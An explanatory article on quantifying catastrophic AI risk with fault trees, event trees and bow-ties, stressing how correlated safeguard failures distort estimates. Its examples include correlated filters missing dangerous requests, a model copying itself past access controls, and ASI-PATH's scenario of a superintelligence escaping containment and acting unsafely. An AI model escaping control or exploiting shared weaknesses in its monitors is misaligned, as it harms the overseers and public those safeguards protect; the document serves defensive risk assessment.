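# Estimating catastrophic outcomes of AI deployment with fault trees and event trees when branches are correlated

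## Risk, dependence and the origin of tree models

Safety engineers use fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of serious accidents that are too rare to count. They split an accident into smaller events, such as a pump failing to start or an operator missing an alarm. They estimate each event's probability from records, tests or expert judgement, then combine the probabilities into an estimate for the whole accident. The method matured in the nuclear industry in the 1970s. In the last few years, researchers have tried to apply it to artificial intelligence to estimate how often a deployed system, or many systems at once, might cause harm on a very large scale.

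The arithmetic is short, and when it goes wrong, the reason is usually that the analyst forgot to ask whether the small events tend to happen together. For example, two hospitals may use assistants from different vendors that run on the same underlying model, and both assistants may fail on the same morning for the same reason. An analyst who treats those failures as independent will get the wrong overall probability, in some cases by a factor of thousands.

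### What risk means

The usual starting point is a definition from two risk analysts, Kaplan and Garrick, in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each scenario *s* therefore comes with a likelihood *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

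R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick thought the common definition of risk as probability times consequence was misleading, because the product doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death both give one expected death, but hardly anyone would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities from the worst one down, which gives a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

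The list of scenarios is never complete, as critics of nuclear risk analysis stressed. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a line called "other" for every scenario nobody has thought of, and giving it a probability like the rest. We always have at least the evidence that none of these scenarios has happened yet. The strength of that evidence depends on how long people have been watching, so it is very weak for an AI model released three months ago but stronger for a reactor design with decades of operation.

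Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished frequency from probability, two words that most people use interchangeably. A *frequency* is how often something happens over many repetitions, for instance twice per year. A *probability* is a degree of confidence. They illustrated its scale with an imaginary basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who assigns an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. An analyst who is unsure about a frequency can then express that doubt as a probability, as in "90% confident that this happens less than once in a hundred years".

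In calculations, frequency and probability differ mostly in their units, and only a frequency can be larger than one. If outages occur at random at a steady average rate of *f* per year, the probability of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−f). At 2 per year that is about 0.86. At 0.01 per year it is 0.00995, which is so close to the frequency that engineers often use the two interchangeably, and for rare events this is harmless. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of a university textbook, gives "probability per unit time" as the normal way to express likelihood. A frequency multiplied by a probability is still a frequency, so two outages per year, each with a 1-in-100 chance of injuring someone, make 0.02 injurious outages per year.

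### Events that happen together

Suppose Ana and Ben drive to the same office, and each is late on one working day in ten. That 0.1 is the *marginal probability* of Ana's being late: the figure for someone who knows nothing about Ben. The *conditional probability* that Ben is late given that Ana is late is the figure for someone who has just seen Ana's empty chair. The chain rule connects the two:

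P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Ana and Ben's late days are *independent* if Ana being late doesn't change the probability that Ben is late, so that P(B given A) is still 0.1. Both are then late with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 day in 100. Multiplying the marginal probabilities this way works only when the events are independent. The chain rule always holds, and it extends to more events by conditioning each new event on all the earlier ones.

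Suppose Ana and Ben both have to cross a bridge that is closed on 4% of days, and both are late when it is closed. On the remaining days each is late one time in sixteen, independently of the other. Each is still late on one day in ten overall (0.04 + 0.96 × 1/16 = 0.10), but both are now late on about 4.4% of days (0.04 + 0.96 × 1/256). The probability that Ben is late given that Ana is late has risen from 0.1 to about 0.44. Their late days are *dependent* because Ana's lateness, though it doesn't cause Ben's, is evidence that the bridge is closed.

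The effect grows with the number of people. The table compares groups of two and five colleagues, and in every case each person is late one day in ten.

| | No shared cause | One shared bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two are late | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| At least one of two is late | 0.190 | 0.156 |
| All of five are late | 0.00001 | 0.040 |
| At least one of five is late | 0.410 | 0.305 |

With five colleagues, the bridge makes an empty office about four thousand times as likely, but it also makes it *less* likely that anybody is late. In general, if the marginal probabilities stay fixed, positive dependence raises the probability that all of several events happen and lowers the probability that at least one does.

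For two events the reason fits on one line:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The first two terms on the right are fixed, so whatever dependence adds to "both" it must take away from "at least one". With five colleagues the average number of late arrivals is half a person per day, bridge or no bridge. The bridge only gathers the lateness into fewer and worse days. (With three or more events there is a catch: the rule needs a dependence that pulls all of them the same way, as a single shared cause does. It is possible to construct three events that are positively correlated in every pair and yet are less likely to happen all together than independent ones would be.)

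### Where the trees came from

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which tried to estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident at an American nuclear power plant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees for this kind of question. The study's analysts broke the accident into observable events, assigned each a probability, and used the logical relationships between the events to calculate a total. They also had to decide how to treat components that fail together. The aerospace and chemical industries later refined the methods, and regulators built them into their rules.

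An *event tree* runs forward from one initiating event, such as a pipe break that drains a reactor's coolant, and branches at each safety system or operator action according to whether it works. Every path ends in an outcome, such as a safe shutdown or a damaged core. In a *fault tree*, the analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top and works backward to what could cause it, then to what could cause each of those causes. AND gates join causes that must all happen, and OR gates join causes when any one is enough. Analysts often use the two together. For example, a fault tree for the emergency pump can supply the probability of the "pump fails" branch in an event tree.

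Both kinds of tree include outcomes that require every one of several events and outcomes that require at least one, so ignoring dependence can make an estimate too low or too high. If a disaster requires a test, a monitor and a human reviewer all to miss the same fault, an analyst who assumes independence will normally underestimate its probability. The same assumption overestimates the probability that at least one of a thousand deployments will have an accident this year. No general correction, upward or downward, would therefore fix a tree whose author ignored dependence.

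### What counts as a catastrophe

A tree needs a definite outcome at its end, and "catastrophe" is too vague. SB 53, a law on advanced AI models that California enacted in September 2025, provides a usable threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the law's text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets the casualty threshold, although summaries tend to shorten it to fifty deaths, as Jackson and colleagues do in a footnote.

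The statutory definition also restricts what the AI model must have done. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or that evades the control of its developer or user. A faulty update that disabled hospital software across a country for a night might injure hundreds of people without meeting any of these conditions. The size of the harm is the useful part of the definition for drawing trees, so from here on a catastrophe means harm beyond either of the statute's two numerical thresholds in a single incident, whatever the AI system did to cause it.

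The words "single incident" make dependence part of the definition of a catastrophe. Suppose 51 deployed systems each injure one person. If the injuries happen on 51 unrelated occasions over a year, they don't count as a catastrophe, but if one faulty update causes them all within an hour, there is a good case for calling them a single incident. The expected number of injuries may be the same in both cases, just as the bridge left the average number of late colleagues unchanged.

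### Why AI analysts took up the method

Part of the reason is legal. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. These duties took effect in August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission due to start a year later. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to meet them. Providers may instead show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out.

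Companies that sign the Code commit to steps that follow Kaplan and Garrick's three questions fairly closely. They identify a model's systemic risks, write scenarios for each, model the risk, estimate it, and then decide whether it is acceptable. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, modelling means setting out the pathways by which a risk could lead to harm, and estimation covers both probability and severity. The Code applies to models rather than finished products, but its recitals extend the assessment, where reasonably foreseeable, to the software into which others build the model. This matters for fault and event trees because the software and staff around a model provide most of the safeguards in a deployment.

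Under Measure 3.3, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories should model the risk using "at least state-of-the-art methods". Jackson and colleagues observe that the Code doesn't specify what those methods are, and that SB 53 and the safety commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul also give little detail on methods. The LessWrong post *a call for better risk modelling* argues that outside researchers can raise the standard for AI companies by improving the state of the art themselves.

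Jackson and colleagues put questions of this sort to a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and governance, and reported in 2026 that there was no consensus. The candidates included fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks (graphs in which each event has a probability that depends on its direct causes), but the field had not settled which of them suits which class of AI risk. If two groups model the same scenario with different structures, comparing their results is itself a research problem. The experts came closest to agreeing that the field should expect to need several models and compare them. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage and still produce the same ranking of precautions, which is often enough to make a decision.

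Twenty-two people are too few to represent the field, and the paper is mainly about catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons. It also covers some loss-of-control scenarios, but gives less attention to ordinary deployments that go wrong. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a broader literature review, also reports a "lack of stable scientific consensus", and adds that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management.

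Interest in trees also comes from dissatisfaction with what AI companies measure now. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues object that most public risk estimates stop at a model's capabilities. A test score that shows a model can write malicious code is an input to a risk estimate, but it doesn't measure how often attacks will succeed or how much damage they will do. To build a tree, the analyst has to fill in the steps between the capability and the harm, and Touzet and colleagues list both fault trees and event trees among the tools worth adapting.

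Tree models are far from a perfect fit for AI. Reactor engineers could name most of the ways a valve might fail, but Jackson and colleagues stress that general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody listed beforehand, so a tree's scenarios may be incomplete. As the bridge example would suggest, there is also a problem with the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between the probabilities it combines, and Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism.

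## Building an event tree for a deployed AI system

An event tree small enough to work by hand can show how a missed dependency affects an estimate. In this example, electricity distributors use an AI agent to run their networks. It reads the sensors, reroutes power around broken lines and schedules repairs. A single provider supplies the agent to many distributors and sends them all the same updates. The example and all its numbers are illustrative. The analyst wants to know how often a faulty update will end in a catastrophe.

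### What starts the tree

An initiating event has to happen at a particular moment, so that the analyst can estimate how many times a year it will occur. Many items on lists of AI risks don't meet this requirement. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) splits each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and where possible treats a model's dangerous capabilities as the hazard. A capability is a lasting condition with no yearly frequency, so the analyst has to start the tree from the moment when someone uses it or something goes wrong.

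The distributors' agent could have several event trees, starting from a faulty update, the publication of a prompt weakness (wording that makes the agent ignore its instructions), or an attempt at misuse. These events need separate trees because their safeguards differ. The provider's tests can stop a faulty update, but they end long before someone publishes a prompt weakness, and the outcome then depends mostly on how quickly the provider notices and patches it.

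The frequencies also come from different sources. The provider can count faulty updates in its release records, but someone has to judge how many people will attempt misuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split that judgement into the number of actors who might try and the number of attempts each will make in a year. Language models could raise either figure, since more people may be tempted to attack and each attacker may work faster. The method comes from SaferAI, the research group behind Touzet and colleagues' paper. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) used it to build nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack.

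The analyst also has to count the initiating events at the point where the tree begins. Faulty updates in the provider's complaints log have already got past the tests, so multiplying their number by the tests' miss rate would count the tests' effect twice. In the example, the provider produces 2 faulty updates a year, counted before any testing.

### From safeguards to a total

Next the analyst lists the safeguards that could keep the faulty update from causing harm, in the order they act. The provider tests each update, then releases it to a few distributors and watches for trouble before sending it to the rest. If the fault still reaches every distributor, their operators can switch the agent off and run the network by hand. The list can also include conditions that nobody designed as safeguards, such as whether the update arrives during a winter storm.

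Each safeguard becomes a branch with two sides, "works" and "fails". When a safeguard works, the sequence stops, so that side needs no more branches. Three safeguards therefore give four paths instead of the eight possible combinations of "works" and "fails".

Every path then gets a label, which should include the size of the outcome. Here the last path, on which all three safeguards fail, ends in a blackout that just passes one of SB 53's two thresholds. Matthew van der Merwe's 2026 report on cyberattacks against the US power grid covers a far larger blackout, affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, according to the summary in *Threat Modeling* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. That is about ten thousand times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. Because the two blackouts differ so much in size, the frequency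 of one can't be used as an estimate for the other.

What remains is multiplication. Suppose the tests miss a faulty update with probability 0.1, the staged rollout misses it with probability 0.2, and the manual fallback fails with probability 0.05. If the three are independent, the frequency of catastrophe is

2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.002 per year

or once in 500 years. Many people would accept that.

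Now suppose the rollout team watches the same measures as the testers, such as error rates and response times. A fault that didn't disturb those measures in the laboratory probably won't disturb them in the field either, so the rollout misses 0.8 of the faults that the tests missed. Suppose also that the operators, when they take over by hand, plan their switching with demand forecasts from the same underlying model. Given that both earlier safeguards have missed the fault, the fallback now fails with probability 0.3. The frequency becomes

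2 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048 per year

or about once in 21 years, which is 24 times as often. The rollout accounts for a factor of four and the fallback for a factor of six.

| How a faulty update ends (illustrative) | Per year, assuming independence | Per year, with dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests catch it before release | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Rollout catches it at a few distributors | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| It reaches everyone, and operators take over by hand | 0.038 | 0.112 |
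| It reaches everyone, and the fallback fails | 0.002 | 0.048 |

Both columns add up to two updates a year. Over ten years, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 2% in the left column and 38% in the right.

### Conditional on the path so far

The original figures could all be correct measurements of the individual safeguards. Suppose the provider plants 1,000 faults in trial updates and tries every safeguard on every fault, whatever the other safeguards did. The tests miss 100 faults, the rollout misses 200 and the fallback fails on 50, which gives the original marginal probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05.

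The safeguards tend to miss the same faults. Of the 200 faults that the rollout misses, 80 are among the 100 that the tests missed, and 120 are among the 900 that the tests caught. The rollout therefore misses only 13% of the faults that the tests catch, but in real operation those faults never reach it. Of the fallback's 50 failures, 24 are among the 80 faults that both earlier safeguards missed. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives an expected count of one fault in the thousand getting past all three safeguards, but the actual count is 24.

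By the chain rule, each branch needs a probability conditional on everything earlier on its path. For the rollout branch, the analyst should ask the expert, "Given that the tests have just missed this fault, how likely is the rollout to miss it too?" If the analyst instead asks, "How often do staged rollouts miss faults?", the expert will tend to answer 0.2, which is a correct answer to that question but not the conditional probability the branch needs.

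Good evidence for these conditional probabilities is scarce, especially for branches late in the path. With 2 faulty updates a year, the illustrative provider sees a fault get past both the tests and the rollout about once in six years. After a decade, it would have one or two cases for judging whether the fallback fails 5% or 30% of the time in that situation. It could plant faults, as above, but it would then have to assume that they resemble real ones.

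### How finely to split a step

The provider surely runs many separate tests, and the analyst could give each one its own branch. The analyst could instead merge the tests and the rollout into a single branch called "fault reaches every distributor".

Murray and colleagues see advantages in splitting an event tree into narrow steps. An expert has fewer things to consider at each step, and it is easier to see which mechanism drives the risk. Narrow steps are also easier to match to benchmarks, since most benchmarks test narrow skills. But when experts answer a broad question, such as whether a state-backed group will get into a network, they can draw on what they know of how such attempts turn out, including routes they would never think to list. If the question is split, somebody has to list the routes and will inevitably leave some out.

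Experts may also picture different mechanisms at different steps. Multiplying their answers then gives an estimate for a sequence that none of them had in mind. One expert might estimate the rollout branch while thinking of a fault that slowly corrupts sensor readings, and another might estimate the fallback while thinking of a sudden crash. The second answer would then not be conditional on the path the first expert imagined, even if the question was worded perfectly.

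SaferAI's compromise is a set of working rules for adding or refusing a step:

- Keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step and the model covers every way in which AI might affect it.
- Avoid steps that create dependencies, in the sense that different outcomes would send the attack down different paths.
- Leave out anything that would help the sequence along but isn't necessary for it.
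- Leave out a step if an earlier one already covers the ways it could fail.
- Don't split a step if choosing the pieces would add more error than letting experts judge the whole. This is typical when data exist on the result but not on the mechanism behind it.

Most of these apply easily to the update example. We would drop a branch for "the control room is short-staffed", because a blackout can happen with a full crew, and multiplying by the probability of short staffing would make the total too low. We would also drop a branch for whether the fault shows up on the rollout team's dashboard, because the 0.8 already includes that.

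The rule about data on results is useful because it can spare the analyst from estimating the dependence separately. If the provider's records showed that 8% of faulty updates had reached every distributor, the analyst could put that figure on one merged branch. It equals 0.1 × 0.8 and already includes the dependence. However, the merged branch would not show that the rollout team should start watching different measures.

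The rule against dependencies restricts a model to a single line of steps, but those steps can still be dependent. The update example satisfies the rule because it has only one route to catastrophe, yet the calculation that assumes independence is still wrong by a factor of 24.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) give further reasons to keep models small. A model with more parameters is more likely to have some that are correlated, which amplifies its errors. Extra parameters also give researchers more choices that outsiders will struggle to check. They accept that breaking up a question sometimes improves estimates, but they cite evidence that simple models generally forecast at least as well as complex ones, particularly when data are sparse. Data on AI catastrophes are very sparse, so a tree with five well-defended branches is probably more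 useful than one with fifty.

### Graded outcomes and the order of branches

A branch has two outcomes, but a staged rollout can partly succeed, for example by catching the fault after the update has reached a third of the distributors. The analyst can add a third outcome for late catches or set a threshold, such as counting the rollout as failed once the update has reached more than half of the distributors. Either works as long as the later probabilities are estimated for the same outcomes. The fallback's 0.3 probability of failure is for an outage at every distributor at once. If only half had lost the agent, the others could lend crews, and the fallback would presumably fail less often. If the analyst doesn't state the threshold, one expert may assume a tenth of the distributors and another nine tenths.

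Analysts normally put the branches in the order in which events happen, though the arithmetic doesn't require it. A tree for the 1,000 planted faults could start with the rollout, which misses 200 of them, or 0.2. The tests miss 80 of those 200, or 0.4, so the product is still 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. But the provider could never observe that 0.4 in normal operation, because an update that fails its tests doesn't get a rollout. When the branches follow the order of events, people have some chance of estimating the probabilities from experience.

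### People who adapt partway through

An analyst fixes the branches of an event tree in advance, but the people it describes can change their plans partway through. For example, engineers who notice something odd during the rollout might call in extra operators, which would make the fallback stronger than usual. The analyst can account for such reactions in a conditional probability, as long as the question to the expert mentions them.

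Attackers are harder to include in an event tree because one who fails at a step may try another route or return later with a better idea. Each new route adds a path, and the tree soon becomes unmanageable, which is presumably why SaferAI avoids such steps. Chin distinguishes linear pathways, which suit traditional risk techniques, from non-linear ones with feedback loops and cascading effects. Chin suggests analyzing non-linear pathways with methods such as systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, including its human controllers. A faulty update that passes three checks in turn is close to linear, but a fight between attackers and defenders who both use AI is hard to model with a simple tree unless the analyst limits it to a short period.

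Adaptation also limits how long a total stays valid. After one catastrophe of the kind in the illustrative example, the distributors would surely rebuild their fallback so that it no longer relied on the provider's model. The 0.048 a year is therefore a rate for the first catastrophe, and it would be a mistake to multiply it by fifty and forecast two or three catastrophes in the next half-century.

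### A real estimate: AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti faced all these choices when they assessed, for GovAI, how much AI might raise the risk of a data-damaging worm. Such a worm spreads itself from computer to computer and wipes, corrupts or encrypts the data it finds. They estimate that two of these worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

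Their calculation amounts to a short event tree for each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The branches depend on whether the class can develop the rare and powerful kind of software exploit that such a worm relies on, whether it could do the rest of the work if it had the exploit, and whether at least one member would be willing to launch the worm in a given year, if able. The table gives their median estimates for each class, with the product in the last column.

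| Class of attacker | Can develop the exploit | Can do the rest, given the exploit | Someone willing, if able | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | about 0% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Team of 100, state-level | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Team of 1,000, state-level | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

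To combine the classes, they use 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the product for class *i* and ∏(1 − pᵢ) is the probability that no class attacks. With these medians, the formula gives about a 4% chance of a major worm in a year. This is only a rough check on their published results, which come from simulations over the whole range of each estimate. Finally, they multiply by the damage, using about $150 billion as a rough upper bound.

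AI affects the step in which someone develops the exploit. Halstead and Righetti suppose that anyone can download AI models without safeguards, and that a study finds that these models enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such exploits within three months. Under those assumptions, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1–10 billion a year, with wide uncertainty intervals on either side.

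They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Some estimates differed widely between the groups. The median probability that any ten-person team would be willing to launch a worm was 4% for the authors, 60% for the experts and 90% for the superforecasters. Multiplying the survey medians in the same rough way gives about 38% a year for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters, compared with 4% for the authors. There were two billion-dollar worms between 2009 and 2025, or about 13% a year, which falls between the authors' figure and the other two.

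Besides building the chain, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents directly for the probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Assuming the advance in AI, the median expert said 41% and the median superforecaster 15%, about three times their baselines or slightly more. The ratios agree better than the probabilities themselves, which is somewhat reassuring for readers who mainly want to know whether the AI capability matters. But each wave had only 17 to 21 respondents, and the second, which supplied the survey medians for the chain, had only four experts. The survey also closed in January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought a large improvement in exploit development. Halstead and Righetti don't think their threshold has been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards is public, but they now regard the respondents' forecasts of 2029 and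 2031 for reaching it as conservative.

The formula that combines the five classes is exact only if the classes attack independently. That may not hold, since both 2017 worms used exploits from the same leak. Dependence makes little difference here, though. If the classes' attacks overlapped as much as possible, the yearly probability of at least one attack would fall from 4.2% to 2.9%, and if they never overlapped, it would be 4.3%.

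They deal with dependence over time by counting only the first major attack. That attack might frighten companies into improving their security, or it might inspire copycats, and they see no good way to model either effect. They also leave AI's benefits to defenders out of the main calculation and discuss them separately. They think new AI capabilities would probably raise the risk for between two weeks and three months after release, while users are still installing patches, and that the longer-term effect is unclear.

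The condition on the middle step is too weak. Respondents judged whether a class could do the rest of the work if it had *access* to an exploit, for example because someone had published it. But on the path in the tree, the attackers have developed the exploit themselves. Halstead and Righetti argue that this is by far the hardest part, so a ten-person team that managed it would very likely manage the rest. Its chance of doing both would then be close to 6%, rather than 2% (6% × 33%). The respondents' condition fits the AI scenario better, because getting an exploit from a model is weak evidence of the user's own skill.

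The assumption with the largest effect is that everyone in a class has the same capability. The survey suggests there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, and the estimates give a randomly chosen one about a 1-in-12,500 chance of being able to do the whole job. If either all of them can do it or none can, that is also the chance that *any* of them can. If instead each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one could do it would be about 55% with 10,000 professionals and nearly 100% with 100,000. The true probability must lie between these extremes. Lone hackers launched no major worm after the 2017 leak made the exploits available to them, which favours the low end, although patches closed that opportunity within about three months. Willingness also depends on how many people are in a class, and in a footnote about it Halstead and Righetti concede that a separate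 parameter for the number of actors might have been preferable.

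## Fault trees, from the catastrophe back to its causes

In the update example, the analyst gave the manual fallback a 0.3 chance of failing, but the event tree doesn't show where that figure comes from. The analyst can derive it with a fault tree, which traces the failure back to causes simple enough to estimate.

### Gates, basic events and cut sets

The failure at the top of the tree, here "the operators can't run the network by hand", is the *top event*. Suppose it can happen in two ways: too few trained staff are on shift, or the staff follow a bad switching plan. Either is enough, so an OR gate connects them to the top event. The staff follow a bad plan only if the demand forecast is wrong and they don't notice, so an AND gate connects those two events to the bad plan.

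If the distributors keep rosters, the analyst would gain little by asking why the shift was short of staff, because the records already show how often that happens. A cause that the analyst doesn't break down is a *basic event*.

The table gives illustrative probabilities that agree with the trial of 1,000 planted faults.

| | Over all 1,000 faults | Over the 80 that got past tests and rollout |
|---|---|---|
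| Too few trained staff on shift | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Forecast is wrong | 0.036 | 0.4 |
| Operators don't notice, given a wrong forecast | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Fallback fails** | **0.05** | **0.30** |

At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, making each conditional on the ones before it. In the right-hand column, the probability of a bad plan is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. At an OR gate with independent inputs, the analyst works out the probability that none of them happens and subtracts it from one: 1 − 0.975 × 0.72, or about 0.30. (For rare events, simply adding the inputs is nearly as good.)

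The same tree therefore produces both the fallback's marginal probability of 0.05 and its conditional probability of 0.3. Only the forecast row differs between the columns, because most of the faults that corrupt the forecast also get past the tests and the rollout. The distributors could remove this dependence by buying forecasts from an unrelated source. If that source were wrong 3.6% of the time regardless of the fault, the fallback would again fail about 5% of the time, and the frequency of catastrophe would drop from 0.048 to about 0.008 per year.

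A *cut set* is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is a *minimal cut set* if removing any one event makes it insufficient. The fallback has two minimal cut sets: the staff shortage by itself, and a wrong forecast together with operators who don't notice it. Touzet and colleagues suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which parts of a scenario to quantify and repair first.

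Writing out the cut sets is also a good way to check a tree. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. They list its branches without brackets: AI produces convincing fakes AND human overseers miss them OR AI targets persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplify the content. If AND takes precedence, as it usually does in logic, amplification is a minimal cut set by itself, so it could destabilise the election without any fakes to amplify. They presumably meant the fakes plus at least one of the other three. The ambiguity doesn't matter in a one-line illustration, but in a real calculation a misplaced bracket could easily account for most of the estimated probability.

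### Joining the two kinds of tree

When a fault tree supplies the probability for the "fails" side of a branch, the probabilities inside the tree have to be conditional on the path so far, as the branch's own probability is. An analyst who built the fallback's tree from the distributors' everyday records would get 0.05 and reintroduce the mistaken assumption of independence inside the fault tree, where it is harder to see.

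Analysts can also join the trees at the initiating event to form a *bow-tie diagram*, named for its shape. The fault tree on the left shows how the event could arise, and the event tree on the right shows what could follow. In the update example, the fault tree would show how faults get into an update and would have to produce a frequency (the 2 per year) instead of a probability.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from other industries, describes a bow-tie diagram whose central event is an AI model copying itself during or just after training. The left side shows controls meant to prevent this, such as keeping the model off any network or requiring several people to approve access. The right side shows controls meant to limit the damage, including automatic detection of copies and incident response plans.

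Physical access controls appear on both sides of Koessler and Schuett's example bow-tie. If the model copied itself because those controls were weak, they probably won't do much to contain the copies either. Treating the controls on the right as independent of those on the left would therefore underestimate the probability of the outcome. Koessler and Schuett warn that bow-ties ignore interactions between causes, consequences and controls.

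### One cause in two places

The problem with the access controls is a general one. Suppose a company puts two filters in front of an AI agent, and a dangerous request gets through only if both filters miss it. Both filters run on the same model. With probability 0.01, a flaw in that model (U) makes both filters miss the request. Each filter also has a 0.09 probability of missing the request for a reason of its own (A for the first, B for the second). U, A and B are independent, and the numbers are illustrative.

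Each filter misses the request with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.91 = 0.0991. Multiplying the two filters' probabilities gives about 0.0098, which is wrong because it treats the shared flaw as two unrelated flaws that would both have to be present.

To get the right answer, the analyst simplifies the logic before putting in any probabilities:

(U or A) and (U or B) = U or (U and B) or (A and U) or (A and B) = U or (A and B)

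The two middle terms drop out because each of them requires U, and U is already enough. The probability is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.018

or nearly twice the first answer. The gap widens quickly with more filters of the same kind. With three, multiplication gives about 0.001 and the correct figure is about 0.011. Adding filters can never bring the probability below 0.01, because U is a minimal cut set by itself.

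The mistake can also change which repair looks best. Suppose the company can halve the probability of U or the probability of A, but not both. If the probabilities are simply multiplied, halving A appears to cut the risk by 45% and halving U by only 9%. The correct figures are 22% for A and 28% for U. The rough model ranks the two precautions in the wrong order because it leaves out the most important factor, the correlation between failures.

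So a shared cause must appear as one event with the same name wherever it acts. Fault-tree software will do the simplification only if the names match. If one engineer writes "base model flaw" under the first filter and another writes "vendor model defect" under the second, the software will treat them as two events and return 0.0098.

The rule also applies across the branches of an event tree. In the update example, the tests miss 0.1 of faults, the rollout misses 0.2, and both miss 0.08. Suppose about 77 of the 1,000 planted faults escape both teams because they disturb none of the measures the teams watch. Suppose also that the tests miss 2.5% of the remaining faults and the rollout misses 13.3%, independently. Putting "disturbs no watched measure" into both fault trees as the same event and simplifying then gives all three figures. The 0.8 chance that the rollout misses a fault the tests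 missed also follows from the shared event, so nobody has to estimate it directly.

This works only when the analyst can identify the shared cause. Otherwise, reliability engineers use parametric common-cause models to estimate how often copies of a component fail together, without specifying why.

### ASI-PATH, an early fault tree for AI

Barrett and Baum (2016) drew one of the earlier fault trees for an AI catastrophe in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Their model, ASI-PATH, covers a single family of scenarios, in which people build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. This artificial superintelligence (ASI) gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe, which is the tree's top event. Barrett and Baum don't specify what counts as a catastrophe, but they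 assume that the mere existence of an ASI with such an advantage does not.

Two main branches meet at an AND gate below the top event: the AI gains its decisive advantage, and it then acts unsafely. Each branch needs three conditions.

| The AI gains a decisive advantage | The AI acts unsafely |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence can arise through self-improvement | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
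| Someone builds the seed AI | It doesn't make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters it |

If any of the six is missing, the catastrophe doesn't happen. Further down, the tree has alternative routes to the same event. For example, a seed AI might be a new design or a computer emulation of a whole human brain. Emulation would require successfully scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital representation and running the simulation.

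Barrett and Baum combined the fault tree with *influence diagrams*, which are Bayesian networks with extra nodes for decisions. The decisions here are possible interventions, such as setting up review boards for risky research or funding work on safety. An arrow runs from each intervention to the events it could make more or less likely. For instance, arrows run from review boards to every route to a seed AI and to the event "ASI is created without superintelligence containment". These arrows make the branches dependent, since a world with weak review boards is more likely both to get a seed AI and to get one that nobody has tried to contain.

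Every event in the model is either true or false, with no probabilities attached, because Barrett and Baum judged that rigorous estimates would need far more research than they could fit in the paper. They also left two of the gates undecided, marking them "AND/OR?". One of these connects the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI. If any one measure is enough for safety, the group fails only when all four fail (AND), but if safety needs all four, one failure is enough (OR). Suppose, for illustration, that each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing. The group then has about a 6% chance of failing with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each combination of gates, which would at least keep the disagreement visible.

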